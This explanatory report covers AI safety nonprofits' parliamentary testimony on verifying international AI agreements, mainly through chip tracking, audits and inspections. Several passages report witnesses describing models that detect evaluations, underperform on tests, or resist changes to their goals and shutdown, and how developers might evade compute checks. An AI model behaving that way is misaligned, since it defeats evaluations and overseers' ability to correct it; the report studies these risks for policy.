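# Nonprofit AI safety organisations before parliaments and UN advisory bodies: their evidence on AI verification and how it is weighed

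## What is AI verification, and which nonprofits raise it with governments?

AI verification means checking, to the satisfaction of another party such as a regulator, a customer or a rival country, that a claim about the development or use of an AI system is true. For example, a company might claim that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or a country might claim that it is training nothing larger than a treaty allows. AI safety nonprofits have raised verification with parliaments and UN advisers, often because they want governments to agree on limits to the most advanced AI, and governments would need a way to know whether others were keeping to those limits.

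On 26 November 2025, Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave evidence to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. Luc Thériault, the member who had proposed the committee's study of AI, asked him to explain the "off-switch" proposed in a MIRI document. According to the committee's transcript, *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), Bourgon replied that he wanted countries to be able to agree to stop pushing the frontier of AI and then "to verify and enforce those agreements". He did not mean a device that would shut down all AI development. He said countries could not yet do this and also lacked the political will.

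Bourgon wants countries to stop the race to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at every mental task. (This is roughly his definition; some bills and witnesses use different ones.) The other witness that day, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain, told the members that he could not define superintelligence and questioned whether a moratorium on something nobody can define was the right course. His objection applies to verification as well as legal drafting, because inspectors need something to count or test, which "better than humans at everything" does not give them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) avoid the word in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a book-length study of how states might check each other. They also avoid "frontier AI", the usual name for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, because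 they think such terms suit domestic regulation or technical and philosophical debate better than international politics.

### What there is to check

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power used to train or run AI. People measure compute in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or, more roughly, in chips. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that the biggest models need tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

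Training builds the model from data. The chips process an enormous body of text or other material and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Developers then usually add a shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, to shape how the model behaves.

Inference is the use of a finished model, whether to answer a question or to take a step as an AI agent. It used to get little attention in discussions of regulation. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, so inference can matter much more to what a system achieves. A rule that covered only training would miss that contribution.

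An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It might be a few hundred questions about laboratory biology, or a staged situation in which the model has a chance to cheat. Some evaluations run automatically, while others need human testers.

A verifier could do quite different jobs: checking how much computing a party uses, what its models can do, or whether the developer has kept its promises.

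Computing is the most physical ingredient of AI. Chips sit in buildings, draw electricity and cannot be copied like files, so Harack and colleagues regard hardware as the easiest ingredient to govern. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists that advises the Secretary-General, came to much the same view in its June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. But a count of chips reveals only the scale of the work, and two hundred inconspicuous server rooms may hold as much computing power as one conspicuous data centre. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small sites with little loss, and that better algorithms will keep getting more ability out of the same hardware. Both would make a fixed limit on computing easier to get round.

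A country can prove that its AI model has a capability by demonstrating it. Proving that the model lacks one is much harder, since a failed test may only mean that the tester prompted it badly or that the model performed below its ability. Bourgon raised a version of this problem with the Canadian members: models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and he thinks this threatens the validity of all safety evaluations from now on. "All" may be too strong, but good behaviour in a test is clearly weaker evidence if the model can detect the test.

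Promises concern what people do, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it would run or removed private information from its training data. Iulian Serban, a research director at the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, discussed the removal of private information in January 2026 at *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, a hearing of the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said that all the large language model companies claim to filter their data but do not do it adequately. He wanted outside auditors to examine the training data and the filtering, and to see how engineers build the models and what they decide along the way. Questioning the finished model from outside would not settle whether a company kept such a promise, so someone has to give auditors access.

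### Why rivals need checking more than regulators do

Within one country, a law can achieve a good deal even if compliance is checked imperfectly. A regulator can demand documents, and courts can punish a company that lied, even if the lie is discovered two years later. Between rival states there is usually no such authority. Each has to decide whether to hold back while unsure what the other is doing, and neither wants to be the only one bound. Bourgon told the committee that if one actor decides the risk is too great and slows down, that does not stop anyone else from building the dangerous system.

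Harack and colleagues explain the logic with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats. If the same players meet again and again, cooperation can hold, provided that each can detect cheating and respond to it. A small example shows how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose that in each round both sides get 3 if they comply and 1 if they race, while a side that cheats undetected gets 5. Suppose also that each side values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, and that cheating comes to light after *k* rounds and ends the agreement for good. Complying is then the better choice only if

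δ^*k* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

With δ at 0.9, the agreement survives a delay of six rounds (0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53) and collapses at seven (about 0.48). The payoffs are invented, but the general lesson that quicker detection can substitute for greater patience or trust doesn't depend on them. The game leaves out the possibility that a single successful act of cheating decides everything. If a secret project could give one state a permanent advantage, the threat of punishment in later rounds would do little to deter it, and verification would have to detect the project before it succeeded.

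States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Harack and colleagues, who draw this contrast, expect AI to be closer to the chemical case because states are likely to want a high degree of certainty before they sign, given what they may believe is at stake.

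They will also want to keep their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the University of Oxford research group behind the study, says an ideal scheme would show one party that another is following the rules while protecting both parties' most important secrets. Fear for trade secrets was another reason the biological convention never got its protocol, since inspectors would have had to look into the civilian biotechnology industry. Inspecting AI would be at least as awkward, because the model a treaty inspector would most like to examine may well be its owner's most valuable property.

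Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They held out much less hope for AI in weapons. In the same month, Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, listed research problems that need significant progress before states could confidently check rules on large-scale AI. The two assessments hardly differ on the state of verification in 2025, and the more optimistic forecast from Harack and colleagues depends on work that somebody still has to fund and carry out.

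### Who is asking

The organisations that take these matters to governments include research institutes, campaign groups and some that are a bit of both.

MIRI is the oldest of the nonprofits discussed here. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and by its own account its original goal was to *speed up* progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had come to see that getting such a system to share human values was a problem, and the institute turned to what is now called alignment, the study of how to build AI that reliably does what its makers want. MIRI now believes that the leading companies will build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves that problem, and it asks for a stop to AI development "altogether" until someone does. Bourgon made a narrower request in Ottawa. He would keep today's chatbots, self-driving cars and drug-discovery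 tools, and stop only the race to AI that exceeds humans in every way. A complete halt is easier to define than a partial one, but verifiers would have vastly more to police.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of a university and was publishing under that name by 2023. According to its *About* page, its leaders are Robert Trager, who works on international relations, and Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning. The initiative studies the technical and policy sides of AI risk. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* credits it with informing discussions at the UN and in the EU, the UK and the US, though the School is its parent institution and so not a neutral source. Harack, Trager and their co-authors, one of whom works at MIRI, want governments to track AI chips, support research on verification, and keep AI facilities away from secret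 military equipment so that inspectors can visit later without causing alarm. They do not campaign for any particular treaty.

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. At the launch, LawZero (2025) described its main project, "Scientist AI", as a system meant to understand the world and answer questions truthfully without acting on its own. LawZero said the system could therefore monitor AI systems that do act on their own. Serban asked legislators for regular independent audits with full access to models and training data, and for protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

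ControlAI is openly a campaign group, founded and run by its chief executive, Andrea Miotti. Its *About Us* page lists draft bills, viral videos and advertising-style campaigns. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which may lobby much more freely than a research charity such as MIRI. ControlAI calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) describes a coalition of countries that would enforce the ban through inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring, modelled on nuclear weapons controls, but the summary does not explain how an inspector would recognise a violation. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers backed ControlAI's call for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

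The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, funds research and runs campaigns. According to Fortune (2026), it was one of LawZero's first donors and still supports it, alongside the Gates Foundation and others. Two of its leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have testified in Canada. In 2025 it organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be built safely. One signatory wrote in a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI that more than 800 other prominent figures had signed.

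Some groups focus mainly on one government. AI Governance and Safety Canada, a nonpartisan nonprofit, has made recommendations to the federal government since 2022, and asks what people can do "in and from Canada" to make advanced AI safe. The transcript *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2026) records four requests that the group's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, made to the same Commons committee in January 2026. He wanted AI to become a cabinet priority, Canada to lead global talks, the country to prepare for shocks such as job losses and cyber-attacks, and national hearings to give the public a say. He wanted the talks to lay the groundwork for a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis leaves them no alternative.

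These groups share a worry but propose different remedies. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want a ban on superintelligence, and MIRI goes further on its own page. LawZero is working on a safer design, and its witness asked for audits. The Oxford researchers work on verification methods and leave the choice of agreement to governments. The camps overlap, since Bengio signed the call for a prohibition and is also building an AI system that he hopes will be safe.

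Audits and bans make different demands on a verifier. An audit examines an existing model at a known company, and it fails if the company or the model deceives the auditor. Verifying a ban requires confidence that no hidden project exists anywhere, and Harack and colleagues single out this kind of negative claim as hard to establish. Their best answer is to keep track of advanced chips. The world's supply is finite, so each chip that inspectors can account for leaves fewer for a secret programme, provided nobody is making chips in secret.

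## How does a nonprofit get its evidence before a legislature?

A nonprofit can put its case to lawmakers publicly, through a committee, or privately, in a briefing. A committee can hear the nonprofit's staff in person (oral evidence) or accept a document from them into its record (written evidence). A briefing is a meeting with a legislator or an aide that leaves nothing in the committee's record. ControlAI uses both routes. Briefing a committee member can also help a nonprofit get invited to testify, because members have a large say in who appears.

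The AI study by the Canadian ethics committee, at which Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified, shows the public route from its first step.

### From a motion to a witness list

A Canadian standing committee can start a study on its own initiative if the subject falls within its mandate. On 17 September 2025, Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, moved that the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics study AI, the challenges it poses and how to regulate it. According to the committee's minutes, his motion called for at least four meetings, an invitation to the AI minister for the first, a report with recommendations, and a comprehensive government response.

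The members discussed Thériault's motion for about twenty minutes, at the end of a bad-tempered meeting about something else. According to the transcript (House of Commons of Canada, 2025), his reason for proposing it was the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chair, John Brassard, wanted privacy included because it was the committee's main business. Leslie Church asked for a look at surveillance pricing, in which sellers use a customer's personal data to set the price. Abdelhaq Sari raised biased algorithms and the use of AI to process access-to-information requests. Sari also suggested settling the scope before choosing witnesses, but Thériault preferred to start and let things become clearer along the way. The committee agreed to the motion by consensus, without anyone having mentioned verification.

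Brassard told Church to send the names of any experts on pricing to the clerk, who runs the committee's business, and to the analyst, a researcher from the Library of Parliament. Members usually propose witnesses this way. For the committee's review of conflict-of-interest law, its planning subcommittee asked members for their witness lists by 1 October and recommended basing the work plan on the combined list. A nonprofit can also write to the clerk and offer to appear, but it helps a great deal if a member already knows of it.

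The choice of witnesses can bias a committee's report. Geist (2026) argues in *AI Without Canada* that this happened when the Commons heritage committee studied AI and the creative industries. The committee heard 43 witnesses over seven meetings, most from groups representing rights holders and cultural industries, and recommended that AI developers get permission before training on copyrighted work. Geist, a law professor, had testified and disagrees with the recommendation, so he is not a neutral judge. The committee members may also have invited the rights holders because the members already favoured their position.

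The ethics committee's subcommittee recommended starting the AI study only after the conflict-of-interest review. The first hearing took place on 26 November without the minister, Evan Solomon. Brassard told members that the clerk had tried eight or nine times to arrange a date with him. Solomon appeared on 5 February 2026 (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026), after at least five hearings with other witnesses.

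### What fits into five minutes

The committee's rules, adopted in June 2025, give each witness five minutes for an opening statement. The first questioner from each of the three parties then has six minutes, including the answers. In later rounds, Conservatives and Liberals get five minutes a turn and the Bloc gets two and a half. With two witnesses, the opening statements take 10 minutes, the first round 18 and the second 22.5, for a total of about 50 minutes of an hour.

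The timetable is slightly flexible. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #1 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Brassard offered to give the Bloc extra time if the other members agreed, and on 26 November Thériault got five minutes in the second round. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) records that a few days later Brassard let Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, speak for six minutes. The timetable can also tighten, as when the hearing with the Future of Life Institute on 2 February 2026 began late because the House was voting.

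Verification of an international agreement came up in only one exchange on 26 November, when Thériault asked about MIRI's "off-switch". Bourgon answered in about 250 words, less than two minutes of speech. He said that MIRI had sketched a model agreement and had begun to list what it would take to enforce and verify one. Thériault went on to ethics and the comparison with nuclear weapons without asking what was on the list. The next member used his five minutes to ask the other witness, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain, about European regulation.

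A member with five minutes has to choose between following up a stranger's technical point and asking about what worries constituents. This affects verification more than most subjects because the hard questions come in the follow-up. A witness can say "We can count chips" in a few seconds, but someone then has to ask about chips that nobody declared, or about a model that performs below its ability in a test, and each answer raises another question. A warning or a simple request fits the format better because a witness can finish it in one turn.

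Sharing an hour with other witnesses makes it even harder for a nonprofit to present its evidence. The notice for 26 January 2026 scheduled Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, who wants groundwork for a treaty, with the head of the Human Line Project, a group concerned with the harm chatbots do to their users. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti shared the second hour with the AI researcher Steven Adler. A famous witness can also get most of the questions. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (2026) recalled that Yoshua Bengio drew "the lion's share" when Bengio, Geist and Colin Bennett appeared before the Commons industry committee in March 2026.

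Written evidence is the natural place for technical detail. At the November hearing Guilmain offered to send a short brief, and Michael Barrett, a Conservative, invited him to answer one question later in writing. But only the clerk may distribute documents to the ethics committee, and only in both English and French, so a witness cannot hand out a technical paper written in English. Members also have to read what they receive. Thériault could ask about the off-switch because he had read MIRI's document himself.

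### The report and the reply

After the hearings, the analysts usually draft a report, which the members review in private. The ethics committee lets each member bring one aide to private meetings, and the clerk keeps a single copy of the transcript for members and their staff to consult. Outsiders therefore cannot see which piece of evidence changed a paragraph, or who had it removed. According to a notice in the House of Commons of Canada's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the Canadian Labour Force* (2024), such reports usually contain recommendations as well as a synopsis of the testimony. A nonprofit's testimony can thus appear in the synopsis without being reflected in the recommendations.

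That report came from an earlier AI study that did complete the full process. The Commons human resources committee adopted the motion for the study in June 2023, heard 21 witnesses, received 10 written briefs and tabled its report eleven months later. The Government of Canada then responded to the report's eight recommendations.

The government does not always reply to the ethics committee's reports. In June 2025 the committee re-adopted two reports from the previous Parliament, on phone-searching tools and on social media, because prorogation (the formal end of a parliamentary session) had come before the government replied. The committee's AI study has also moved slowly. In April 2026, The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026) reported that the chair attributed the delay to competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship.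 The unofficial tracker myparliament.ca lists 26 February 2026 as the last time the committee discussed the study. A specialised committee might have more patience for technical evidence, and in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, Legree (2026) found cross-party interest in creating one that December.

### Canada, Westminster and Washington

The route is similar in the UK and the US, but the rules differ in ways that matter to a small organisation.

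| | Canadian House of Commons | UK Parliament | US Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of witnesses | Members propose names; clerk and analysts build a schedule | The committee decides, usually with advice from its staff and after an open call for written evidence | The chair, from the majority party, decides; the minority can demand time for its own witnesses |
| Interests and funding | No general duty on witnesses to disclose funding | Members must declare their interests; committees can ask witnesses about theirs | Non-government witnesses in the House must disclose related federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments |
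| Oath | Possible but unusual | Possible but unusual | Common in investigations, less so in policy hearings |
| Protection for testimony | Parliamentary privilege | Parliamentary privilege | Mainly defamation law; the constitutional protection for speech in Congress belongs to members |
| Government reply | Within 120 days, if the committee asks for one | Within two months, by convention | No general duty to reply |

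The UK's open call for evidence is the easiest place for an unknown group to start, since anyone can respond without a member's help. In Washington, a nonprofit needs a supportive committee member, preferably from the majority party.

None of the three generally requires witnesses to tell members which private donors support them. The American disclosure rule covers government money, so a nonprofit funded by philanthropy may have nothing to declare. The Canadian ethics committee's rules cover translation, travel costs and sound checks, but not funding. At the first AI hearing, Barrett asked Guilmain about people with large AI investments advising on AI policy, but no member asked either witness who paid for his work.

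Members might also want to know about connections other than money. Leahy appeared for Conjecture with a colleague, Gabriel Alfour, and the two helped to write a text from which ControlAI's advice on briefing lawmakers takes one of its stock lines, that AI is "grown, not built". A member who hears this argument from a company in December and a campaign group in January could easily take it for two independent opinions, though there is nothing improper in sharing it.

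Bourgon suggested that the House ask the heads of AI companies to testify under oath about the dangers. Canadian committees can require an oath, but if a witness misleads them, sworn or not, they can only report the matter to the House, which may find the witness in contempt. In the United States, lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath. An oath does little for a forecast, but it is more useful for claims of fact, such as whether a company ran a particular safety test.

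Parliamentary privilege allows a witness in Ottawa or London to accuse a named company of hiding something without facing a lawsuit over the testimony. The Canadian transcripts carry a warning that this absolute privilege does not extend to people who reproduce them. A nonprofit that makes the same accusation on its website does not have this protection.

In 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 recommendations on AI, and the government had two months to respond (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). Ministers must reply, but they may reject every recommendation. An American committee cannot count on a reply, but Congress can write its own bills and controls the budget.

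### Private briefings

In a briefing, unlike in a hearing, a nonprofit can have up to 45 minutes, faces no rival witness, and can find out what the listener has not understood. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI's policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, gives the fullest account of such briefings.

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the Lords, and just under a third came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She also held eight meetings with staff alone. At first she looked for politicians with an interest in AI, which was slow. She then found that unsolicited emails worked better than she expected, provided she kept following up. By her estimate, 80–85% of the parliamentarians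 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Members of the Commons typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to research AI.

Her pitch begins with the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, because she thinks the claim would carry little weight coming from her. She then presents opinion polls and press cuttings, and draws comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe. She advises against dense technical detail because politicians need to be able to repeat the argument to others. This is sensible advice for a campaigner, but she says almost nothing about verification beyond remarking that companies in other dangerous industries must meet "verifiable safety standards" before they build. A briefing, unlike a hearing,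 is long enough to cover verification, but ControlAI used the time to discuss the danger.

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met later supported the campaign publicly, acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. She treats this as the best sign that the briefings worked, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Her reasoning is fair, and public support also lets others count the supporters.

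The figure is still weak evidence that the briefings persuaded lawmakers. Those who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails, and García Martínez does not report how many she wrote to. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have signed after reading a letter. The request was also fairly mild. Supporting targeted regulation does not mean endorsing ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence, let alone a way of inspecting for it. Nearly a third of the lawmakers she briefed sat in legislatures with no power to make treaties.

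The Canadian programme is larger. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, which is over a quarter of the 448 seats in the two chambers. Samuel Buteau, who leads the work and used to be a safety researcher at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, briefed 34 of them in February 2026. ControlAI says, without giving a source, that no other nonprofit's entire team briefed as many in Canada that month. These numbers show impressive effort and access for a small organisation, but ControlAI does not report how long the meetings lasted, whether some lawmakers came in groups, or how many took any action afterwards.

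The group also lists appearances before two Senate and two Commons committees, three of which accepted its written submissions "as evidence". This means that the submissions are part of the record, not that the committees approved of them.

### Where testimony ends and lobbying begins

In Canada and the United States, an organisation can make the same argument to a committee as testimony and to a legislator in private as lobbying. Canada's Lobbying Act exempts submissions to parliamentary committees in proceedings on the public record. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act likewise exempts testimony to a committee and material submitted for the public record of a hearing. A private meeting to urge a new law counts as lobbying in both countries, but an organisation has to register only once its paid staff do enough of this work.

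The UK register is far narrower, covering consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. An employee of a campaign group who briefs backbenchers does not have to register, so what the public knows about García Martínez's 70 meetings depends largely on what ControlAI and the lawmakers choose to reveal.

Charity law also limits lobbying, depending on the organisation's purpose. An American research charity such as MIRI may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its activities, and technical advice that a committee has requested in writing does not count towards the limit. ControlAI's American arm, as a 501(c)(4), has no such limit. In England and Wales a charity may campaign for a change in the law that serves its charitable purpose, but it cannot exist for a political purpose. Canada dropped its cap on charities' policy work in 2018, but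 the work must further the charity's purpose and be non-partisan. A nonprofit without charitable status avoids most of these restrictions but gives up tax advantages.

Registration in Canada could provide an outside check on ControlAI's figures. In January 2026 the Commissioner of Lobbying lowered the registration threshold for organisations to eight hours of lobbying in any four weeks, counting all paid staff and preparation time. If Buteau held 34 separate meetings in February and each lasted 45 minutes, as in Britain, they came to 25.5 hours. Even at 15 minutes each, they would have passed the threshold. Each month, a registered organisation must report its arranged conversations with MPs and senators, including names and dates. It files these reports itself, but filing a false one is an offence, so they are better evidence than a web page. The ethics committee is reviewing the Lobbying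 Act in a study it adopted on the same afternoon as Thériault's.

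## What did nonprofit witnesses tell the Canadian Parliament?

Between November 2025 and June 2026, witnesses from MIRI, AI Governance and Safety Canada, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI testified before House of Commons and Senate committees. Most of them wanted Canada to work towards an international agreement to keep anyone from building superintelligence. They said much less about how countries would check that others were complying. At the ethics committee, most of their comments on this were replies to Luc Thériault, who raised it at four hearings.

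### Building an off-switch before anyone agrees to use it

In his opening statement on 26 November 2025, Malo Bourgon of MIRI said that governments could control the specialised chips and enormous data centres that the race to superintelligence depends on, though Canada could not do it alone. Thériault asked him about an "off-switch". According to the House of Commons transcript, Bourgon said this would be the technical, institutional and legal capacity for governments, if they ever wanted to, to restrict how companies develop, deploy and spread the most powerful general-purpose systems.

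Bourgon was asking governments to prepare to verify an agreement before they had made one. That order makes sense because, if a frightening incident suddenly made a halt politically possible, governments might sign a treaty within weeks but could not set up inspections that fast. He did not tell the members what the preparations would involve, such as who would count the chips or what an inspector would look for inside a data centre, and left those details to MIRI's draft treaty and technical reports.

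His other answers help explain why he prefers monitoring chips to relying on tests of finished models. He said that a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, because all of these help it succeed. Models had begun to show clumsy versions of this behaviour in tests, and he expected more capable ones to get better at recognising when they were being tested. He also questioned whether companies should openly release models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and thought governments should probably know who can train the most powerful systems. Open release matters for verification because inspectors cannot trace every copy of a model that anyone can download.

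When a member asked which government Canada might learn from, Bourgon named the UK, whose AI Security Institute he considered the best-resourced government body in the field. He also suggested that Canada hire its own experts. This advice matters for verification because a government that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's account of what the model does.

### Monitoring the precursors

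Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture appeared on 1 December. Leahy told the committee that he advised ControlAI, and Alfour said that he had helped to found it. Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, prevent its development in Canada, and begin negotiating an international prohibition. As evidence that rivals can cooperate, he cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a Cold War-era agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

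Leahy and Alfour wanted the agreement to cover "precursors" as well, the things a developer would need or build on the way to superintelligence. Alfour explained that some precursors have other uses, such as data centres, which are good for the economy, and hacking tools, which offer military advantages. Others are more specific, such as AI that can advance AI research without human oversight, which might set off a runaway cycle of improvement. He thought countries should regulate precursors with other uses only by agreement, so that no country bears the burden alone or has to act on "blind trust".

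This idea partly answers the complaint that nobody can define superintelligence, because an inspector can count chips in a building or ask how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems carry out. When the Liberal member Linda Lapointe asked what the witnesses would measure, one of their examples was the number of people still needed to develop AI. As that number falls, a runaway cycle becomes more likely. The measure is attractive because an inspector would not need to judge how intelligent a model is. However, a company could keep idle researchers on its payroll to look safe, and one that had only automated its routine testing could look dangerous. The witnesses did not suggest a threshold.

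Thériault asked how governments could restrict precursors. According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript, the witnesses proposed stopping research programmes aimed at superintelligence, limiting the open release of models, and putting stop buttons and kill switches in every data centre, with clear rules about what operators may do there. They also called the list of precursors "a moving target", because building superintelligence gets easier as technology improves. A treaty would therefore need a way to update its list, and every addition could restart the argument over what inspectors may see.

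Thériault also asked them about Bourgon's off-switch. They did not know the proposal in detail but liked the general idea, mainly for social and political reasons. One of them had asked an employee of a large technology company whether he could shut down all its servers. The employee said no, because nobody in the company knew where they all were and what was running on them. A single anecdote about an unnamed company is weak evidence, but if it is typical, a company could unknowingly give an inspector a false declaration.

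After the Liberal member Abdelhaq Sari pointed out that borders matter for nuclear weapons in a way they do not for software, the Conjecture witnesses agreed that nuclear programmes are easier to control because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are conspicuous. Data centres share some of these advantages, but a finished superintelligence would probably be a computer file that nobody could fully delete. Its developers might not recognise what they had built until later. This is a strong argument for intervening early. It also sets a very high standard for verification, because inspectors who missed one project could not correct the mistake afterwards.

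Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. A witness replied that every country loses once somebody builds superintelligence, but that stronger AI brings advantages until then, so an agreement is essential. This answer explains why Russia and China might want to join, but not how Canada would find out what they were building if they refused.

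### From satellites to auditors

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada wanted Canada to lay the groundwork for a treaty. On 26 January 2026, Thériault asked him why he did not simply call for a global ban. Tessari L'Allié agreed that the world would need one, or at least a pause, and that every country would have to take part. He said that if companies in downtown Montreal were developing a nuclear technology that endangered everyone around them, the government would send in the police. He did not say how the police would find out which building to go to.

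Thériault had come close to asking when he observed that people can see nuclear weapons, whereas AI is "a black hole", and wondered how anyone could control it. Tessari L'Allié replied by describing the rivalry between the United States and China and their shared interest in avoiding disaster. He later told another member that his group had asked for little new regulation in its white paper, partly because it is so hard to monitor AI and regulate software. This is hard to reconcile with his request for a treaty, which would require more monitoring. He could have argued that data centres are easier to monitor than software, but that argument came from the next panel.

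Andrea Miotti of ControlAI asked Canada to recognise the threat from superintelligence, form a coalition for an international prohibition, and ban its development at home. Thériault had read ControlAI's written brief, which proposed international inspections and controls on the supply chain for advanced chips, and asked how this would work in practice. Miotti said that the necessary data centres are visible from satellites, some of them as big as a small town, and that very few companies make the hardware inside. He said governments could require the operators to disclose whether a customer was developing superintelligence, and could shut down a data centre that did not comply. He compared this to tracking uranium and plutonium, according to the House of Commons of Canada.

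Miotti told the committee where governments should look and whom they should ask, which is more than it had heard before. The main gap is how the operator would know which customers were training forbidden models. Permitted and forbidden models would both take thousands of chips and months to train, and a forbidden model is forbidden because of what it will eventually be able to do. The comparison with uranium is also weaker than it sounds, because weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, while the chips that might train a superintelligence also run the chatbots and medical tools that Miotti wants to keep. Satellites would help little if a developer spread the work over many small sites.

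Miotti's favourite precedent was human cloning. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, Japan and the UK banned the cloning of people, many other countries followed, and he said that no country pursues it today. This is a fair example of a few countries starting a wider ban. But he described no inspections behind the cloning bans, so the example is not much help with AI, which governments have much stronger reasons to pursue in secret.

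Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified alongside Miotti as an individual. He asked for "verifiable international agreements" and independent auditors. Most of his evidence was about checking companies. OpenAI had publicly made it a priority that ChatGPT should not simply reinforce whatever users told it. According to Adler, the company had not tested for this before releasing a version that fed some users' delusions, although he had run such tests himself for less than a dollar. He wanted companies to state which risks they had considered, how they had tested for them and what they had found, and to give others a way to verify the account. Companies that did not want to publish this information could show it to a regulator.

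A question from Michael Cooper, a Conservative, showed why an auditor would have to look at the product in use. Cooper said that OpenAI, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, had claimed up to 99.8% accuracy for a filter that detects content about self-harm. Adler, who had helped create the filter, replied that companies like to talk about what their safeguards can do, which is different from what they do in practice, and that a good tool has no effect if it isn't used. So an auditor who tested only the filter could confirm the company's figure and still miss a failure to use it. Adler also acknowledged that nobody yet knows scientifically how to keep the most advanced systems under control. Until somebody does, auditors can confirm that a company ran its tests, but not that the tests were enough.

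### "Absolutely feasible"

Thériault asked the most direct question about verification on 2 February 2026. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute appeared that day with David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal who had initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Thériault quoted an article in which Aguirre had written that computing power is easy to quantify and monitor, and asked them about "the technical feasibility of a verification scheme".

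Aguirre answered that it was "absolutely feasible" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2026). He said that advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and that essentially one company makes them, using machines from one other company. He said the chips also have built-in security features that could verify how much they are working and on what kind of task. He added that manufacturers could and should set them up so that someone could disable them remotely, as an owner can disable a stolen phone.

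Aguirre was the first of these witnesses to describe a mechanism for verification rather than just where to look. But he did not distinguish what chips can already do from what they would have to be made to do. A security feature that protects a chip's owner from thieves would need more work before a foreign inspector could use it to check the owner. Harack and colleagues had thought this kind of checking still needed a few years of serious effort, but the members heard nothing about the work involved.

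Krueger agreed with Aguirre but in effect argued for a different approach. He could imagine chips that run only approved types of AI system, or that report their location so that governments can recall them. But he thought it would be more robust to stop making the chips, and to stop building and maintaining the factories that make them, than to set up a complicated system of technical verification. His proposal would make checking much simpler because there are far fewer factories than chips, but it would be enormously expensive and would not deal with the chips already in use. Krueger thought the expense was justified because he expected superintelligence in about five years.

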